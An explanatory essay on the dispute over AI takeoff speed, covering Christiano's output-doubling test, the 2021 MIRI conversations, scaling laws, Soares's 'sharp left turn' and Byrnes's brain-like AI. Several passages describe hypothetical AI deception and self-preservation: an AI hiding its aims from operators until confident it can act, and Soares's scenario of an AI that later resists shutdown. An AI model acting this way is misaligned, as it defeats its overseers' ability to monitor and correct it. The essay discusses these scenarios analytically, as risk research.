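# How scaling evidence changed the dispute over AI takeoff speed after 2021

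## What the takeoff dispute was about at the end of 2021

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness to abilities far beyond human ones. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, treats its speed as a key open question about AI risk. People who worry that advanced systems will escape human control have argued over it since at least 2008, because much of their planning depends on the answer. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why. If takeoff lasts years, everyone can see a transformation under way, researchers can test weaker systems before stronger ones exist, and governments have time to act, though the outcome then depends on the usual complicated interactions among states and companies. A takeoff of hours or days gives little warning.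 Researchers would need their safety methods ready beforehand, with no trial and error on the actual system, and whoever built the first such system would decide nearly everything.

People arguing about takeoff often confuse three questions: how fast it is, whether it is continuous, and when it begins. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. In a continuous takeoff, each system is only somewhat better than the one before, however short the interval between them. In an abrupt takeoff, which many writers call discontinuous, ability or impact jumps far above the earlier trend in one step. A takeoff can be both continuous and fast. If a laboratory's systems got 5% better every hour, each step would be small, but within a week the systems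 would be more than three thousand times better than at the start. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an attempt to map the arguments, treats speed and discontinuity separately.

When takeoff would start was a separate question. In December 2021, Paul Christiano, who had run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to try to do what people want), told the podcast host Daniel Filan how likely he thought it was that AI would be doing most human tasks much faster than people. He put the chance at 5 to 10% within ten years, about 25% within twenty and perhaps 50% within forty. He was more confident about how long the transition would last once it began.

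The argument took its classic form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" was the nickname for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades or centuries and no single moment of change. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built a human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would make it superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, which has made his version of the gradual view dated.

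### Christiano's output test

Christiano took over the case for gradual takeoff in 2018 with his essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds a powerful system, somebody will build a weaker version that already matters a great deal. To make the claim checkable, he tied it to world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected this to happen, and he also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

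Output that doubles in four years at a steady rate *g* satisfies (1 + *g*)⁴ = 2, so *g* is about 0.19, or 19% a year. A one-year doubling is growth of 100%, and the eight-year and two-year doublings correspond to about 9% and 41% a year. World output in 2021 was growing at 3 or 4% a year, which doubles it roughly every two decades. Christiano therefore predicted that before growth became explosive, the world would go through a period of growth several times faster than any in living memory, and that people would notice.

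"Slow" is a strange word for this. A short post, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, works through a simple case in which AI can replace human workers one for one, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Adding 3% annual growth in human output, and setting human output at 100 in the year when AI draws level, gives these figures:

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the previous year |
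|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 89 | 1 | 90 | |
| −3 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 94 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 97 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| +1 | 103 | 300 | 403 | just over 100% |

Total output more than doubles between year −4 and year 0, before it first doubles in a single year, so this world counts as a slow takeoff even though its annual growth rises from 6% to 100% in four years. Tripling each year is close to the fastest that AI output can grow under this definition of slow. If it quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would arrive before any four-year doubling was complete.

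Christiano told Filan that his best guess was one to five years between AI that has effectively doubled human productivity and AI that has made human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of that interval lasting a month. Christiano had also argued in 2018 that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, since weaker systems transform things before the strongest ones exist. A later post is titled *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* began as a list because people kept giving unexpected answers when asked what they meant by “slow” and “fast”.

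Christiano wasn't sure of his side either. Around the end of 2021, he put the chance of a fast takeoff, meaning a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, at about one in three. He gave a 10 to 20% chance to the wilder kind of world that Yudkowsky expected.

### The conversations of 2021

Between September and December 2021, Yudkowsky, Christiano and several colleagues debated takeoff in a chatroom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, published the logs almost unedited. He and Christiano first discussed takeoff there on 14 and 15 September (MIRI, 2021), and they returned to it several times that month and again in October and November. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2021) lists the other main participants: Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford,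 Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Richard Ngo, who by then worked at OpenAI. Christiano had moved to the Alignment Research Center, a small research organisation.

Yudkowsky rejected the output test as a description of what he expected. His main view was that world output would keep growing at about 5% a year, his rough figure for the existing trend, until an AI killed everyone within seconds. There would be no year of 19% growth before that, and never a year of 100% growth in an economy people would recognise. If an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as a doubling of world output, he was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before it.

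The disagreement also rested on different views of the economy. Yudkowsky thought that regulation and institutional habit already kept most clever improvements from having much effect. He pointed out that scientists could design a vaccine in a day and then spend far longer getting permission to sell it. An AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would not shorten that delay. Weaker AI might therefore be impressive for years while barely raising world output, but an AI strong enough to bypass the institutions would not be held back by them. Christiano replied that housing and medicine were the wrong places to look, and that factories, computer chips, solar panels and data centres could absorb a great deal of AI without special permission.

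Cotra framed the disagreement without economics by asking how long a system would take to improve itself to superintelligence, on a range from two hours to two years. Christiano ruled out a sudden jump to a two-hour system, because a system that could do it in two years would come first. He thought the two-year system would come years earlier. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but saw no reason why the gap should be that long. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and humans.

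### Why they could not find a bet

Yudkowsky repeatedly said that people with gradualist views are surprised by events such as DeepMind's AlphaGo beating a champion Go player in 2016. Christiano answered that anyone who makes this claim should be willing to predict what will happen next. He offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose, but they still had great difficulty agreeing on a bet.

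Yudkowsky expected business as usual followed by a sudden end, while Christiano expected smooth growth all the way to the end of the world, if the world ended. Both would therefore forecast the next few years by extending existing trend lines. Their forecasts differed more in the range of outcomes they allowed than in direction. For Codex, the programming assistant OpenAI released in the summer of 2021, Christiano guessed that revenue would climb quickly to some starting point under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would greatly surprise him. Christiano's complaint was that a forecast that wide is hard to refute, so it deserves little credit when the ordinary thing happens.

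World output was also a poor subject for a bet. Christiano proposed betting that a year of 10% growth would come before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky could win that bet only if the world ended, and then nobody would be left to pay him. He did concede that growth of that size, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement in their predictions about mathematics. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, would fit his view better if it came before AI had much effect on growth. Christiano put the chance at one in three that such a proof would come before world output was growing at a sustained 7% a year. Two days later he added that this would not surprise him much, since nobody knew how hard formal mathematics was for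 AI compared with economically useful work. Their predictions therefore differed less on this example than Yudkowsky had hoped.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more clearly about how much a single invention could improve AI. Christiano said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, one clever idea helped more than quadrupling spending on computing. He acknowledged that the transformer, the neural-network design behind OpenAI's GPT language models, had beaten that mark in translation when it appeared in 2017, by a factor of about 100 for English to German and 10 for English to French. He expected no more gains that large, because more people were now searching and the easy ones had already been found. Yudkowsky expected more of them. Their disagreement was about observable events, but it raised the question of how much work could go into an idea before it stopped counting as one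 idea. The bet they eventually recorded was instead about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### What the training curves measure

Near the end of the first session, Christiano asked whether graphs of loss against model size would look distinctive once a system reached the general core of intelligence Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer had made such graphs jump, and Christiano thought it hadn't made them jump by much.

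A language model first learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, in a stage called pretraining. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. For example, if the text is "the capital of France is Paris", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, on that word, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. The loss shown on a graph is an average over many words.

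Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform 10²⁴ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to earlier models, that predicts loss from model size, amount of data or training compute. A common form is *L* = *aC*^(−*b*), where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by 10%, a loss of 3.0 should fall to 2.7 after one such increase and to 2.43 after two.

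Software progress is improvement from better methods and data rather than more chips, such as a new training method that reaches the same loss with half the operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from software progress, so a training run with three times the operations and a method twice as efficient has six times the effective compute. Open Philanthropy built its forecasting reports on takeoff speeds around this measure.

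Christiano used these distinctions when he talked to Filan. He said the cost of getting the same work out of an AI system was halving roughly every year. But he attributed more than half of the recent progress that people could feel, perhaps two thirds, to increases in scale, with spending on the largest training runs doubling about every six months. That could not go on indefinitely, and he did not expect it to continue as AI came close to transforming the economy. An abrupt jump was easier to imagine when researchers were working with tiny models and somebody could build one a thousand times larger. By the time they spoke, training runs cost $10 million or more, and each further tenfold increase left less room for such a jump.

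However, a scaling law predicts a model's loss, not which tasks the model can perform. Yudkowsky expected trends in measured quantities to hold more often than not, but to become less related to what people cared about. He also said that the system that ends the world might at first show no great jump on existing tasks, then improve much faster on others that few people were yet testing. He could therefore accept that loss would fall smoothly and still expect an abrupt takeoff.

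## The case for an abrupt jump

Yudkowsky thought AI's effect on the world could jump even if the technology improved steadily, so smooth curves did not reassure him. Better technology has to produce better thinking, which then has to change something outside the computer, and in his view either step could happen in jumps. He made this argument on 14 September 2021, in a running commentary on Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* that opens the chat log Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

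### Precursors and thresholds

Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's premise that a slightly worse AI would come before an incredibly intelligent one, but not his conclusion that the slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much. A system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability, and a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. AlphaGo added little to existing AI methods, yet it broke the trend in Go. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

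Christiano claimed that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but thought the gap might be a month, or even an hour. He drew an analogy with nuclear piles. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor had an almost critical pile an hour before they had a critical one. A pile's behaviour depends on its multiplication factor *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leaves in the next generation. Yudkowsky compared *k* values of 0.999 and 1.001. After *n* generations, *N* neutrons become *Nkⁿ*, so over 10,000 generations a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 at the lower value and grow to about 22 billion at the higher one.

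The arithmetic supports the idea of a threshold, but it doesn't show how fast an AI would cross one. At *k* = 1.001, a population takes about 693 generations to double. Neutron generations are short, so the population in a reactor still doubles quickly. If each generation were a training run lasting months, an AI would cross the same threshold almost unnoticed. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore also requires short cycles or large gains per cycle.

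A week later, in a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano read the historical cases differently. He argued that the Wright Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was an industry with many people making small improvements. He thought a jump like the atomic bomb was the most extreme that was plausible for AI. Even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

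He conceded more on Go. He estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind's AlphaZero program stood about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, or sixteen years of progress at the old rate. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, he put it about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, up from his first estimate of five or six. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did. Yudkowsky suspected that people could always look back and find some measure on which a surprise had been predictable.

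Impact can also jump because incentives change. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that has different aims from its operators and can hide 95% of what its actions mean. It doesn't act on those aims, because it expects its operators to catch it. They see a system that avoids whatever they dislike and conclude that training has worked. When its ability has grown only slightly more, it becomes confident that it can hide everything, and it acts. Developers face a similar threshold. If their AI could do alarming things but could not yet secure the world against other AIs, they would have reason to keep it quiet.

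Yudkowsky expected regulation to hold weaker AI back until a stronger one could bypass it, but regulation could also hide progress. He thought world output stays on trend because it combines so many things, with so many bottlenecks, that improving one barely changes the total. A self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations is almost worthless in an existing city. It would be valuable in a new city with fenced roads and no other cars, but regulations stop people from building such a city. When Christiano and Cotra pointed to less regulated industries, Yudkowsky conceded that if the whole chip-making cycle absorbed AI labour without other bottlenecks, this would matter more to takeoff than he usually assumed.

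### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but have never got 10% of the way to the Moon. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. It shaped human brains for chipping flint and outwitting other humans, yet people later designed nuclear plants without any further redesign of the brain on that scale. He concluded that some fairly small change must have made many abilities possible at once. If such a change could arise through evolution, AI researchers might come across one too.

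Christiano had answered this in his 2018 essay, arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so their uselessness is weak evidence of what will happen when engineers select for it. An optimising process tends to make steady progress on whatever it selects for, while other traits can change very quickly. Engineers will aim for usefulness from the start, so if general intelligence helps, they will build crude versions early, even if these are slower or more expensive, and improve them step by step. He thought this explained the human case more simply than the idea that intelligence is unlike every other technology.

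Yudkowsky considered this an argument from ignorance because it gave a reason why AI might develop differently from hominids, then treated smooth progress as the default without showing that it was. He argued that evolution's aims did not determine how cognition works, and that the hominid case shows a small design change can bring a large, sudden gain in general ability. For Christiano to be right, researchers would have to find something general enough to double the world economy in four years, without anyone finding something much more general in the meantime. Yudkowsky granted that gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a neural network little by little to reduce its errors, might follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution had.

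The two men also disagreed about what separates humans from chimpanzees. Christiano thought it was mostly brain size, along with the changes that usually come with a bigger brain. Primate and bird brains had been growing at an accelerating rate long before humans appeared. He extrapolated from the effect of brain size among humans and estimated that a chimpanzee would fall about four standard deviations below the human average, comparable to a person with an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky replied that most people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains rather than small ones. Elephant brains weigh three or four times as much as human ones, and large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than hominids could. If size were enough, he argued, intelligence should have appeared much earlier.

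Cotra pointed out that this showed only that better brain algorithms had arisen somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, not that there had been a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require the later innovation in the same way, though he still expected many changes to brain circuitry in that period. This concession weakens the analogy, because the human case looks like a jump due to the short distance from chimpanzees to humans. Yudkowsky had also said that he would have to change his views on AI takeoff if humans differed from chimpanzees mostly in brain size, and adding more of the same brain brought predictable returns.

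In November he tried another version to explain why investors might miss general intelligence as it developed. A thousand years ago the fastest animals were not humans, so an investor who cared only about speed would have kept improving cheetahs. General intelligence produced fast machines only after a great deal of it had accumulated. Christiano replied that humans are good at breeding animals and could have helped improve cheetahs long before they could build a car. Early general AI should likewise help engineers with their existing work, which would make it valuable before it was overwhelming.

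### The EfficientZero quarrel

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky thought he had found an example of the jumps that Christiano's view ruled out. A new system, EfficientZero, had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind had trained an earlier system, MuZero, on 200 million frames, though MuZero played better. Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view in the part of AI research closest to general intelligence (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021).

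The size of the jump depended on the measure. EfficientZero's mean and median scores were 2.7 and 2.8 times the previous best for that amount of play. Yudkowsky wanted to know how many frames the older method would have needed to match it. The independent writer Gwern estimated about four times as many as EfficientZero used, based on a comparison with the more efficient of two versions of MuZero.

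Christiano was willing to accept a fourfold gain. He guessed that the same benchmark had seen a twofold gain the year before and a fourfold gain the year before that. The previous record also belonged to SPR, from a much smaller academic group, rather than to MuZero. Combining SPR's method of predicting the game with MuZero's method of searching possible moves was a natural improvement, and few people had worked on it. If DeepMind had already made a similar effort and failed, he would have given a new project of the same size only a 10 to 20% chance of such progress. But Beth Barnes, another participant, was puzzled that DeepMind had not already tried the paper's main trick, which researchers had been discussing since around 2018. Her remark gave Yudkowsky some support, since it suggested that good ideas can go unused for years even near a leading laboratory.

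Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depended on world-changing AI coming from mainstream research, and Christiano said that something like that was essential to it. He expected any line of work leading to such AI to have far more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021. Sample-efficient Atari was at least a thousand times more neglected than that. He would have been truly surprised if EfficientZero had been a crucial ingredient in making robots work. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the last step could not come from a line of work that few people had pursued for two years. EfficientZero was weak evidence about takeoff because a jump in a neglected area matters only if transformative AI can come from such an area.

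### Soares's sharp left turn

Nate Soares, who was running MIRI, made the chimpanzee argument more specific in mid-2022, soon after Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons for pessimism. Soares expected some team to build an AI whose abilities suddenly carry over to domains far outside its training, including physics, bioengineering and psychology. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he called this the "sharp left turn". The AI would not need training on its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without being selected for rocket engineering. He pointed out that humans had abruptly raised nature's records for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

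Soares's larger worry was that the system's good behaviour would not carry over along with its abilities. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, so training keeps pulling a system towards general competence, but he saw no comparable pull towards the goals its designers intended. Evolution had selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans invented condoms once they could reason about that goal. In Soares's story, a company trains an AI to follow instructions, answer moral questions correctly and let its operators switch it off. Everything works until the AI becomes much more capable and starts resisting shutdown.

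None of this requires recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps produce the next. Soares thought that was one way the turn could happen. But humans far surpassed every other animal without being able to understand or rewrite their own minds in that way. A limit on how fast AI can improve itself would therefore not remove the danger he described.

A reader commenting on the post questioned whether skill at science and the coherent pursuit of goals would arrive together, since two abilities can share a deep structure and still emerge at very different times. The reader compared this to mass and energy, which are equivalent. Someone who inferred before the Industrial Revolution that abundant energy would soon let people create abundant matter would still have been badly wrong.

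### Byrnes and the next kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, expects the jump to come from a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argued that large language models will never become superintelligent, meaning able to work things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain. He thinks somebody will instead discover a learning method closer to the brain's. His evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, which he regards as a largely uniform learning system. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and people with basically the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets.

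He guessed that the new method could train a human-level AI on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing used for language models in 2022. Once the method was doing anything that looked clearly relevant to general intelligence, reaching superintelligence might take 0 to 30 more person-years of research. His upper limit for this stage is two years, in which a team of fifteen could do 30 person-years of work. At the lower limit, a single training run would be enough to reach superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built around language models, closing a similar gap takes millions of person-years of research.

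The estimate rests on how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in Byrnes's view, limits how far they can go beyond existing knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work up to human understanding by itself, as AlphaZero worked up to strong play without human games. Most of the difficulty would come before it did anything impressive, and whatever carried it up to human level would soon carry it further. Byrnes explained the result with a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

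rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Many researchers who expect language models to take off quickly think recalcitrance will rise but AI research labour will rise faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low after the discovery, so an ordinary amount of human effort would produce a jump. Self-improvement might shorten the process a little, but he thinks Yudkowsky overemphasised it, because an AI good enough at AI research to improve itself would already be dangerous.

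If Byrnes is right, the smooth progress of language models is poor evidence about takeoff, because takeoff would come from a different kind of AI. He supported this with a 2020 comparison in which transformers and LSTMs, an older neural-network design, followed different scaling curves. But Christiano had estimated that an LSTM with continuing fixes would be only about three times behind a transformer, and Byrnes needs a factor of a thousand. Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* also objected that several newer designs match the transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. One reply was that these designs might all be limited by the approach they share. Another reader complained that the boldest claims rested on intuition, and Byrnes had declined to defend his computing estimate in the post.

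He also answered the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method by arguing that good ideas can stay undiscovered for a long time. Wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin could have appeared years before they did, and the Riemann hypothesis had remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. But Byrnes assumed that AI would be only a modest research tool in the search for the next method, which is harder to believe now that coding agents have improved so much. He himself called them an important development in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026).

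That search is also less neglected than it was. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) reports large investments in alternatives such as pure reinforcement learning. A more crowded search better fits Christiano's conditions for gradual progress, but Byrnes worries more about obscure researchers with toy models. In the same interview, he compared their work to inventing a heat tile for a rocket, which attracts little attention from aeroplane builders because it doesn't improve aeroplanes. The need for a new method also doesn't mean the danger is far away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) dates recent landmark discoveries to 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024, and Byrnes's rough guess in 2025 was 5 to 25 years.

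### What would count against an abrupt jump

Yudkowsky said that if GPT-style systems stopped improving until someone found a new architecture, he would take it as evidence that humans differ from their ape ancestors in kind as well as in scale. Continued progress from simply adding layers should then count somewhat against that view. Christiano objected that OpenAI had already made small design changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky did not count those as architectural innovations. The test was hard to apply because he refused to say what would qualify, not wanting to help anyone find it.

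Investment and revenue offered a clearer test. Christiano predicted that before the end, Google would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip manufacturing would be expanding massively, and the industry's investment and revenue would probably reach trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, but he hoped they could find something earlier to bet on.

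An AI that answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions would not reassure Soares, since he expects systems to do well on such tests before the sharp left turn. A scientific understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without such a turn, although he could not say beforehand which ones. He admitted that his model is inconvenient in that people who doubt it now may get little further warning before it is too late.

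Byrnes made a bolder claim about what language models cannot do, so it is easier to test. In 2025 he said they would never found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. By early 2026 he had stopped saying that they would "plateau", and he admitted that he would probably have underestimated them if forced to guess earlier. He still believed that millions of them, sealed off for thousands of years with no new training data, could not keep building new fields of knowledge on top of one another as humans have done. If language models ever could, he expected that the training that enabled it would also make them more ruthless.

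## The case for continuous but rapid progress

Christiano's side expects AI to far surpass human ability through a series of systems, each only somewhat better than the last, and thinks the whole series may take just a few years. Cotra argued for this alongside him in 2021, and Tom Davidson, who worked at Open Philanthropy, later built an economic model of it. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, hold a similar view. Christiano's view isn't especially optimistic. He told Yudkowsky that his basic reasons for fearing misaligned AI had almost nothing to do with takeoff speed.

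### The slightly worse predecessor

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone has an incredibly capable AI, somebody will have a slightly less capable one, because a worse version of something is easier to build. He thought this pattern had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

A slightly worse design could still be a hundred times less useful, so the argument also depends on a premise about investment. If AI is obviously valuable, many well-funded people will be trying to make it more useful, and they will make easy improvements as soon as they can. That will leave few large, easy gains for one team to find at the last moment. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. Opening one would take the company from almost no sales to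 millions overnight, but a chief executive who cared about profit would have done so years earlier. AI companies look for such gaps, unlike the natural selection that shaped chimpanzees.

On this view, an AI slightly worse than its successor is nearly as useful and changes the world nearly as much. Christiano also argued that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that would only transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits.

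Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. Such systems should take over from human researchers when they become about as fast as the humans, and he saw no reason for them to take over only once they could double their abilities in ten seconds. In September 2021 he described a case in which AI output doubles every year until AI takes over the research, after which the doublings take six months, then three, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to no more than twelve months, and ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would fit inside that year. Growth would accelerate without a sudden leap. Christiano considered this the most extreme fast takeoff that seemed plausible, and he thought it unlikely.

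Cotra asked how long a given AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence. Christiano guessed that this time might be halving each year. At that rate, the first system that needed two years would arrive about thirteen years before the first that needed two hours, so it would have finished long before the faster system existed. Cotra then identified where Yudkowsky disagreed. Both men thought GPT-3 would never reach superintelligence, however long it ran, so its time was effectively infinite. Yudkowsky expected the time to drop from infinity to something small, while Christiano expected it to drop to something large and then keep shrinking. Christiano suspected that a big engineering project could already build a self-improving system, but one so slow that nobody would bother. Nobody has tested that guess, and the argument against a sudden two-hour system depends heavily on it.

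### Which premise Yudkowsky rejected

Yudkowsky denied that a slightly worse predecessor of a transformative AI system would have nearly as much impact, and he also doubted that investors would reliably find and fund it. On 20 September 2021, financial markets were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company he had read about several weeks earlier. Since traders with a strong incentive to act early had reacted so late, he saw no reason to expect wise investment to make AI's effects arrive early and smoothly. Christiano noted the next day that the market had dropped 1.5% since Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself. The example shows that investors can be late, but a few weeks' delay in pricing a debt crisis is weak evidence that a whole industry would overlook a transformative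 product.

Another critic of Christiano's argument, responding to the conversations, objected that extrapolating trends cannot predict entirely new ideas. Christiano answered that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one and needs work to catch up. In a small field nobody may notice it until it pulls ahead, but in a large field people usually invest heavily well before then. Forecasters then have plenty of data on two continuous curves before they cross. He thought solar power, digital computers and deep learning had all followed this pattern. New ideas can also keep an existing trend going. The chip designer Jim Keller has described Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of separate techniques, each of which works for a while before engineers have to replace it.

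The critic agreed that a new kind of AI was unlikely to appear in the next year but would not have been very surprised to see one within ten. Christiano similarly thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within twenty years, and unlikely within five. His argument therefore implies that there will be some warning before a new method takes over, but not which method will win. The critic also doubted that an AI has to become a mature commercial product before it is dangerous. If it doesn't, the warning might be shorter than the history of commercial technologies suggests.

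### Competition or steady spending

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano drew his expectations from highly competitive manufacturing industries. But continuous progress in ability doesn't require competition, since a single company that spent heavily and trained a somewhat better model every few months would also produce it. It does require that spending is already large and doesn't suddenly multiply. Christiano said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world went from spending $100 billion on AI research in its entire history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought an abrupt takeoff very likely if, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, people were unwilling or unable to use it to speed up AI research and then one day that changed.

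Competition matters more to the claim that weaker AI will transform the world first. A monopolist could keep its intermediate systems to itself, and outsiders would then see a sudden jump even though its staff had seen steady progress. Christiano acknowledged that this happens on a smaller scale when a private project does, say, twenty person-years of work before announcing anything. He thought such surprises were becoming rarer. Competition discourages secrecy, because a company that holds back a profitable system may lose the market to one that doesn't.

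### Why the impact comes earlier

For any given arrival date of superintelligence, AI would have more impact at every earlier date in a continuous takeoff than in an abrupt one, because weaker systems would already have been changing the economy for years. Those systems would also help with AI research, which could make superintelligence arrive sooner. Yudkowsky called Christiano's framing disingenuous, since people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected AI's large effects to come later. The two claims are compatible because Christiano was measuring time back from superintelligence, while Yudkowsky was measuring it from 2021.

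Shlegeris argued in 2022 that the difference between a gradual and a sudden takeoff has a huge effect on safety research. One reader replied that many alignment problems would show up early in a gradual takeoff, but that developers would by default train their systems to conceal these problems. Another reader had pointed out in 2018 that a gradual takeoff might produce several competing superintelligences, so that safe ones would have to compete with unsafe ones already in use. Christiano agreed that neither kind of takeoff was strictly easier to survive.

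### Small steps at short intervals

In 2023 Davidson published *Continuous doesn't mean slow* on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Scott Alexander made the same argument in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, his June 2023 essay about Davidson's model, by comparing takeoff to Mount Everest. Each spot on the mountain is barely higher than the spot a millimetre away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it.

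Suppose a company releases a new model every month, and each one can do 20% more research in a day than the last. Each step is small, but the newest model does about 9 times as much as the first after one year, about 80 times as much after two, and about 700 times as much after three. If the same 36 improvements came once a year, the steps would be just as small, but they would take 36 years. Monthly improvements are harder to keep up with. If a thorough safety assessment takes six months, the newest model is about three times as productive as the assessed model by the time the assessment is finished.

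Davidson's forecast is continuous in this sense. He estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He counted an AI as able to do a job if it was clever enough, even if companies had not yet adapted it to the work or given it the necessary machinery. His median was about three years. He gave a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5 years (niplav, 2024, *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*). He then expected another one to twelve months before AI greatly surpassed humans at practically all cognitive tasks.

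The last stage is so short because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. In one of Davidson's examples, a company trains a human-level AI with 10³² operations of effective compute over four months, or about 10²⁵ a second. If each copy needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, a tenth of that capacity can run 100 million copies. Davidson assumed that doubling the efficiency of AI software would by then take 4 million researcher-years. If 100 million copies, each as productive as a human researcher, divided that work perfectly, they would finish in about two weeks, which he rounded up to a month. Real research can't be divided perfectly, so the calculation is more a rough indication of scale than a prediction of timing.

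### How the names changed

The word "slow" obscured the possibility that progress could be both continuous and rapid. When Christiano explained his view on LessWrong in 2018, one reader admitted that the phrase "slow takeoff" had usually vaguely suggested that ordinary institutions would cope. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an early attempt to sort out the terms, distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is "fast, but continuous".

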